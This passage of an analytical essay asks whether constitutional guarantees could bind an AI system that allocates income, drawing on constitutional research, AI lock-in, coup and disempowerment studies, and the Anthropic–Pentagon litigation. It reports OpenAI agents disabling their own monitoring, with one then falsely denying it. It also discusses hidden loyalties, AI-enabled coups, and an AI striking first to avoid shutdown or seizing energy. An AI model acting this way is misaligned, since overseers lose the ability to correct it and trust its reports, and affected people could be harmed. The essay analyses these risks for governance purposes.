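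Elkins and colleagues argue that easily amended constitutions last longer because a frustrated leader can amend them instead of replacing them. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. In the 1990s, a Brazilian president who wanted a second term could get an amendment, and the 1988 constitution survived. But neither president was held to the term limit. These figures measure how long the document lasts, and an easily amended document may last because leaders can remove the parts that restrain them.

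Norway's 1814 constitution is the usual example of a constitution that survived because it was flexible. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years. International IDEA's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (2014) attributes the Norwegian constitution's survival to how easily it can be changed. However, its own list of long-lived constitutions puts the US Constitution, which is among the hardest to amend, first.

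Two of the three researchers, Ginsburg and Melton, later doubted whether amendment rules matter much. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All* (2014), they found that a country's "amendment culture" predicts constitutional change better than its formal rule does. Amendment culture means shared attitudes to changing the constitution, which they measure by how often the country amended its previous one. Their finding shows that amendment habits persist, but not what causes them, since a country with many small parties might amend rarely under any constitution.

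*The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) agrees that context matters but doubts that one number can capture it. Greece requires an election between two parliamentary votes on an amendment, which should give the public a say. In practice, Greeks vote on other issues, and distrust between the parties is the main obstacle to change. Whether rigid rules reduce amendments remains an open question. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* cites six studies that found fewer amendments under rigid rules and four that found no effect. One of the six, by George Tsebelis, found that easy rules permit frequent amendment but do not cause it, which may reconcile some of the results.

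### If AI could hold a rule in place

Every constitution in these studies depended on people who aged, changed their minds and died. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AI could remove this dependence. Their report, published online by Forethought as *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that an institution could use such AI to pursue almost any fixed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

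They list four things that have brought down governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that favours new values, and rebellion from within. AI systems need not age, and a regime staffed by loyal ones would not depend on soldiers or officials who might refuse an order. They assume that most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution together, so no outside rival could overthrow it.

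An AI system could also preserve a rule's meaning better than a text can. Nobody can ask the drafters of 1787 how they would apply a clause to a new case, but a stored AI system that had discussed the clause with its drafters at length could give an answer. An institution could keep copies of the system's data in many places and check them for errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1 percent chance of getting some item wrong, the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and with five copies about 0.001 percent. The institution could also compare the working system with a stored copy and reset it if it had begun to drift from its original values.

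The authors consider their arguments about storing values and fending off threats solid. They are somewhat less certain that AI systems could be made to serve the chosen values and keep serving them. People would first have to learn how to give AI systems the values they intend, and nobody yet knows how to rule out every source of later drift. They also don't claim that lock-in is likely, since people may not want to create an institution they could never change. The economist Robin Hanson, who answered a similar argument by the philosopher William MacAskill in 2022, has long argued that large software systems become harder to adapt as they age. If that holds for advanced AI, an institution might have to replace its systems from time to time, and its values could change with each replacement. *Here Are The Pathways*, a later forum post, treats the danger as serious and lists ways it could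 come about, including AI systems with secret loyalties and AI that faithfully serves bad values.

Copying and checking preserve mistakes as well as anything else. The events that Finnveden and colleagues list as sources of instability have also ended some of the worst political systems. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime after 12 years, and a civil war ended American slavery.

An invented example shows how the stakes grow with time. Suppose drafters are 90 percent sure that a rule is good. A good rule brings a benefit of 1 a year, and a bad one does harm of 5 a year. The drafters can entrench the rule permanently or let people revise it after 20 years. Revision always removes a bad rule, but it also removes a good one 20 percent of the time. The table gives the expected total benefit.

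| Years covered | Rule fixed for good | Rule open to revision after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 8 |
| 100 | 40 | 65.6 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 713.6 |

The choice between fixing a rule and leaving it open to revision makes no difference for the first 20 years and a very large one over 1,000. Which option is better depends on how far we trust later people. If a good rule had less than a 44 percent chance of surviving revision, fixing it would be better, and that advantage would also grow with time. For this reason, Finnveden and colleagues think some things, such as basic human rights, might be worth making permanent. They also suggest an institution that can be changed only by approved means, such as democratic votes. Permanent entrenchment cannot be undone, whereas people who leave a rule open can still entrench it once they have seen it work.

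The most dangerous mistake in a guarantee of income would be about who is entitled to it. A list drawn up in 1789 would have left out enslaved people. They still had some power because slaveholders needed their labour, and hundreds of thousands of them weakened the South by leaving during the Civil War. People left off an AI allocator's list would lack that power because they would have no labour to withdraw.

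## What would bind an AI allocator?

Powerful people have respected written limits partly because they needed labour, but rulers have also needed taxes, soldiers and votes. An AI allocator's needs would depend on who is in charge of it.

If a government or company controlled the allocator and could order it to cut the guaranteed payments, the guarantee would have to restrain the people giving the orders, as a constitution restrains a president. If nobody could overrule the allocator, either because it was too capable or because people could no longer run the economy without it, the guarantee would have to restrain the system itself. A country could also gradually lose human control by handing over one decision after another.

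### Which supports would survive

The table lists the main supports for written limits in the past and estimates how much of each would remain under an AI allocator. The estimates are inferences, since nobody has yet run an economy this way.

| Support | If people control the allocator | If nobody can overrule the allocator |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | almost gone | gone |
| Tax revenue from workers | gone | gone |
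| Soldiers and officials who may refuse | only where people still hold these jobs, or where AI systems refuse | gone, unless the system itself refuses |
| Elections | survive if the loser hands over control | matter only if the system follows the result |
| Courts | survive while somebody carries out their rulings | matter only if the system obeys them |
| Rivals | other parties, companies and countries | only other AI systems of similar strength |

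If humans controlled the machines, the few people who maintained them could still strike. Like the captains in Myerson's model, they could protect their own pay but not that of outsiders. A leader with machine soldiers would not even need captains, and so would not have to pay or fear anyone at court.

Elections would also work differently. A defeated prime minister loses power because officials stop taking his or her orders. If the allocator takes orders from whoever holds the passwords, the winner of an election would also need the passwords to control it.

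If nobody can overrule the allocator, the chance of removal in the earlier compliance condition is close to zero, so no threatened penalty would deter a breach and only the term for duty is left. A constitution cannot depend on a president's conscience, because nobody designs a president's conscience. The makers of an AI system do try to choose its values, though they cannot yet reliably check whether they have succeeded.

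### The argument that people will lose their leverage

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states have served people partly because they could not run without them. Employers needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. A government that can replace all of these with AI loses a reason to keep its citizens content, even if it never sets out to harm them. This can happen without any AI system rebelling. A company that keeps people involved in every decision will be slower than one that doesn't, so competition pushes companies to hand more decisions to AI. The owners of the AI systems can then spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion.

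Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare the result to an oil state in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). A ruler who gets revenue from oil wells has little reason to pay for schools or bargain with taxpayers. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies everywhere a similar source of income. They treat Norway as an exception among oil states, because it had a strong democracy before it found oil.

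The statistical evidence that oil harms democracy is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found no sign that resource income made them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the damage began in the 1970s, when governments took over profits that had gone to foreign oil companies. If they are right, the danger comes less from oil than from rulers' direct control of the revenue, and the same danger would arise with an allocator.

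Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) are more worried about a sudden seizure of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Forethought, they point out that coup leaders have always needed help from many people, any of whom might refuse. AI soldiers and officials could be loyal to a single leader. Someone could also train a hidden loyalty into a system that others believe is neutral, or keep the most capable systems for a small group. Colonel Cho held back his troops in Seoul in 2024, but machines built to obey the president would probably have continued to the National Assembly.

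Economic growth could make a guarantee cheaper relative to output, which may weaken these arguments. If a guarantee costs 20 out of an output of 100, breaking it frees 20 percent of output. If output grows to 1,000 and the guarantee still costs 20, breaking it frees only 2 percent, and a weak sense of duty or a small risk of punishment might be enough to protect it. But recipients would then receive a shrinking share of output. A guarantee set at 20 percent of output would keep up with growth, but breaking it would remain just as tempting.

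AI could also help people defend themselves. Cheap assistants could check every payment, notice a cut the same day and tell millions of people, which would make it easier for Weingast's two groups to act together. Rulers could use similar assistants to watch and divide those groups. Acting together only helps if people can still punish whoever made the cut.

The best reply is probably that people still have leverage and could use it to build strong institutions before it disappears, as Norwegians did before they had oil. The obvious difficulty is Levinson's question about the nineteenth-century vote. If people later become too weak to protect their payments, it is not clear how they would protect the institutions. Habit and people's investments in existing arrangements would help for a while, but no country has shown how long these last without force behind them.

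### Could the AI refuse?

If AI systems replace the people who used to refuse unlawful orders, the systems might refuse instead. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, adopted this idea in a document it calls Claude's constitution, published in January 2026. Anthropic notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many hands, including those of soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and that replacing these people with AI might remove a check. It wants Claude to act as one of the many hands and refuse to help with such seizures.

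*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse anyone, including Anthropic, who wants help to "concentrate power in illegitimate ways". Anthropic suggests judging legitimacy by whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or the press can still check the people gaining power, and whether those people act openly.

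These tests work much better for detecting coups than benefit cuts. A parliament that openly voted to halve a guaranteed income would probably pass all of them. Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown, because nobody can yet confirm that a model's values are good. That seems sensible, but it limits what refusal can achieve, because an AI official could decline an order and then have to let its makers replace it with a version that would carry out the order.

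O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a different standard in *Law-Following AI*, under which developers would build AI agents that refuse to break important laws even when the user orders them to. They think this matters most for agents that do the government's work. A human official who breaks the law risks prison, but an AI agent may not care about punishment, so its designers have to build in obedience to the law. Without it, a lawless leader could have any number of what O'Keefe and colleagues call "AI henchmen".

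A law-following allocator would stop a president who ordered it to withhold payments without changing the law. It would not stop the payments from being abolished lawfully, because it would carry out a two-step repeal like Hungary's as faithfully as it had made the payments. It would also need to determine what the law is. In Warsaw in November 2026, the president and the government recognised different judges as members of the Constitutional Tribunal. An allocator there would have had to choose between them, and the losing side would have accused it of breaking the law.

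### Who writes the text

In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), the political economist Andy Hall argues that Claude's constitution is not a constitution, because "Anthropic writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow." The company could even retrain Claude to believe that whatever Anthropic does is ethical. Hall compares Anthropic's leaders to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and abolished torture but left no structure that bound his successors. Similarly, a new chief executive or a hostile takeover could change Anthropic's values.

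Hall accepts that the document expresses good values and does not think OpenAI or Google has done better. As a modest first step, Hall suggests an outside board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to Anthropic's safety evaluations. The board could delay a model's release by 90 days while independent experts reviewed it, and an employee petition could also trigger the delay.

Publishing the text helps even without such a board. Outsiders can recognise a departure more easily by comparing what Claude does with what Anthropic has promised, and employees who joined because of the promises may object or leave. These employees correspond to the people in Dragu and Polborn's model, whose refusals encourage one another. But they are few, and the company will need them less as AI does more of its work.

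Abiri also objects that the public had no say. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner organisation invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model. Their list overlapped with the company's own by roughly half, and a model trained on it showed less bias on nine measures while performing about as well on other tests. Abiri complains that Anthropic's 2026 document does not mention the experiment. The objection is more serious for an allocator, because the text would determine what people live on. Public drafting would make the text more legitimate, though the cross-country evidence suggests it does little for compliance.

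### A maker's limits against a government

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether an AI maker's written limits can hold against the executive branch. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

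The facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used Claude, so it depended on the department to keep its word. Claude's constitution did not help, because Anthropic wrote it for the models it offers to the general public. Anthropic told *Time* magazine that its military models would not necessarily be trained on the same text.

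On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to drop the restrictions on Claude. If it still refused, he would either label it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without them. Anthropic refused. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

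Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She noted that the Department of War had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic despite treating it as a potential saboteur. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result under a different law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Two of the three judges held that the department could exclude Claude. They reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into the model had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, so the department could not be certain that it would work when needed. They found that the government had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its opinions.

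One of those two judges, Gregory Katsas, had raised the concern at the hearing in May, saying that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

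The government's side has a fair point about democracy. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on. Similarly, few people would want a company to be able to permanently veto an elected government's decisions about income. Abiri, who is much more sympathetic to Anthropic, also thinks such questions should not depend on one chief executive's courage.

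Anthropic's limits held in that the company never agreed to drop them, but the government had no need to break them if it could buy from another supplier. Anthropic's main protection was that Claude was hard to replace. Like strikers' leverage, that protection lasts only until a substitute is available. Abiri cites reports that American forces used Claude during the strikes on Iran in March, after the ban, because they could not quickly remove it from classified systems.

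A government that wanted to cut guaranteed payments could likewise replace an allocator that refused to cut them with one that would. The D.C. Circuit's decision concerns military purchasing, so it would not settle such a case, but its reasoning shows how officials might defend the switch by treating the system's ability to refuse as a defect.

### How reliably models follow written rules

Even if people let an AI system keep a written rule, it is uncertain how well the system would keep it. In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the evaluation group METR said its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low. METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on their training or the company's safeguards. The main reason would not apply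 to a system able to run an economy.

In the same month, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation. The agents interpreted their instructions in a way that removed an obstacle, as human officials also do, rather than openly rejecting a rule.

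We cannot infer from a few incidents how often models break rules, since companies run them on an enormous number of tasks. But an allocator would need to be extremely reliable. If it made 300 million payments a month and got 99.99 percent of them right, 30,000 people would still receive the wrong amount. Staff could correct scattered errors like these, but if the allocator also weakened the checks on its own work, the errors might go unnoticed and uncorrected.

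### Rights that rest on trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, in the hope that self-interest can provide some of the restraint that rules cannot. Under present law, companies may switch off or retrain an AI system as they like. A capable system with its own goals would therefore have a reason to disable people before they disabled it, and people would have the same reason to act first.

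In the model, a side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing, while each side gets 1,000 if both attack. A completed trade is worth 3 to each side, but the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades each side has gained more than 5,000, so a side that expects the trading to continue does better by keeping the peace.

The model leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were necessary, but trading for longer is not always enough. If both sides value later gains less than present ones, the total value of all future trades has a ceiling. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, attacking yields more than weekly trades, which are worth about 3,200 in total however long they go on, but less than daily trades, which are worth about 22,400. Whether peace is better therefore depends on how often the two sides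 trade and how much they gain each time.

People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might, even if AI systems were better at every task, because of comparative advantage. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could complete her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. An AI system that was short of computing power might similarly pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing for more valuable work.

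This works only if the scarce resource is one that people don't use up, such as computer chips. If it were energy, which everyone needs, Salib and Goldstein concede that the AI system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". People could trade land or other property only until the AI systems had acquired it. Comparative advantage doesn't ensure a living wage either, because an AI system might pay someone $2 a day when food costs $5.

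People with little to trade might still get something if fighting them would be destructive. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that each side is equally likely to win. War is worth 40 percent of the original resources to each side, so both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than that. We can extend the example to unequal sides.

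| People's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Least that people would accept | Most that the AI system would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 10% | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.8% | 20.8% |
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A peaceful bargain stays possible as long as the AI system would lose something by going to war. But the least that people would accept falls towards zero, so the bargain might leave them almost nothing. In the last row, they have no bargaining power.

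Salib and Goldstein also argue that law can help two sides expect cooperation from each other, much as Weingast's focal point does. Their game has two stable outcomes, lasting trade and mutual attack, and a law that recognises AI contracts would signal that people intend to trade. Such a signal can help the sides choose the better outcome, but it cannot create gains from trade where there are none. Trade may therefore protect people who own scarce resources or do work that AI systems want, but a guarantee of income is meant for people who have neither to offer.

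### Applying the constitutional record

The constitutional cases suggest several ways to strengthen a guarantee. All of these cases involve people restraining other people, so we can only infer how each method would apply to an AI allocator. The table shows how far each inference goes beyond the cases.

| Recommendation | Evidence from constitutions | If people control the allocator | If nobody can overrule it |
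|---|---|---|---|
| A clear line for violations | mixed | reasonable inference | speculative |
| Organised recipients | fairly good | weaker inference, since strikes are gone | little reason to expect an effect |
| Several independent vetoes | good in some cases, deadlock in others | reasonable inference | speculative |
| Reserves outside the allocator's reach | one main case, with mixed results | reasonable inference | speculative |
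| A protected amendment rule | good against lawful removal only | reasonable inference | speculative, and dangerous if the rule is wrong |

Clear wording is useful mainly to people who are able to respond when it is violated. It helped judges in Illinois and lawmakers in Seoul but did not stop Niger's president. For an AI allocator, a guarantee set as an amount of money would not be clear enough, because a system that shares out the economy's output may also influence prices. Someone entitled to 1,000 a month would immediately notice a payment of 900, but might not notice the allocator making food and rent more expensive. The law could instead define the guarantee as a quantity of basic goods or a share of output, and have an independent body measure it.

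**Organised recipients.** In Chilton and Versteeg's comparisons, rights with a standing organisation behind them fare better. A recipients' association could employ lawyers, keep its own payment records and run its own AI systems to check the allocator's. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, would go further and let tenant councils, tribal governments and other local bodies refuse the use of algorithms in their own areas. They draw on early modern Protestant ideas about lawful resistance to argue who ought to have authority, but give no evidence that a refusal would succeed. An association without labour to withhold would still have votes and publicity, which are useful against a government but perhaps not against a system that ignores both.

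**Several independent vetoes.** Anthropic was a single supplier, and the government could bypass it. If any cut to the guarantee needed approval from five independent bodies, each with a 20 percent chance of being controlled by the government, the chance that the government controlled all five would be about 0.03 percent. But if all five relied on the same AI model for advice, one hidden flaw could mislead them all at once, and the chance might be close to the 20 percent for a single body. The bodies would therefore need systems from different developers.

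The five bodies should be able to veto cuts but not payments. If each could also stop a payment, and each wrongly did so 1 percent of the time, about 5 percent of payments would fail. Poland's Tribunal shows how ordinary people can be harmed when rival veto holders block each other. If the bodies deadlock over the guarantee, payments should continue as they did last month.

A veto could also be physical. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes placing a separate checking system between a building's AI agents and its equipment. If an agent's command would break an entrenched rule, for example by letting a home get too cold, the system blocks it before it reaches the heating. Unlike training, which shapes what an agent is inclined to do, this check limits what it can do. Ghoroghi admits that the checker may be wrong, so somebody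 must audit it, and that blocking a command must leave the building in a safe state.

The analogy with an allocator fails for a guarantee of income, which requires somebody to produce and deliver things. A checker can block a forbidden command, but it cannot force a system to produce or deliver anything.

That is the main reason to keep reserves outside the allocator's reach. Alaska's experience suggests that people would need an enforceable claim on a reserve, not only the reserve itself. They would also need physical control of it, because an account that the allocator can freeze is of little use. Six months of food and energy in local hands would give people six months to organise, sue or vote. If Salib and Goldstein are right about trade, a law could also let people lease their land and energy to AI systems but not sell them, so that people always had something to offer.

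**A protected amendment rule.** Hungary and Portugal show that the rule for changing a guarantee needs as much protection as the guarantee itself. For an AI allocator, the rule would also have to cover changes to the system and its data, because somebody could retrain the system, replace it or change the data that define who counts as a recipient, all without changing the legal text. Each of these changes should require the same approvals as an amendment, and nobody should have enough access to make one alone.

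Deciding how much to protect in this way is harder, because an AI system might hold a mistaken rule in place for a very long time. Ghoroghi suggests entrenching a rule if the worst harm that today's decision-makers could do to absent or future people by changing it is greater than the worst harm from being slow to change it. A minimum income easily passes this test, since losing it could kill people, but the exact payment above the minimum probably does not.

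The list of recipients could be made easier to lengthen than to shorten. An ordinary majority might add people whom the drafters had wrongly left out, while removing anyone would need the full procedure. Under the Illinois pension clause, the legislature may already raise pensions but not reduce them. The drawback is that later taxpayers could not take back promises that earlier legislators had failed to fund.
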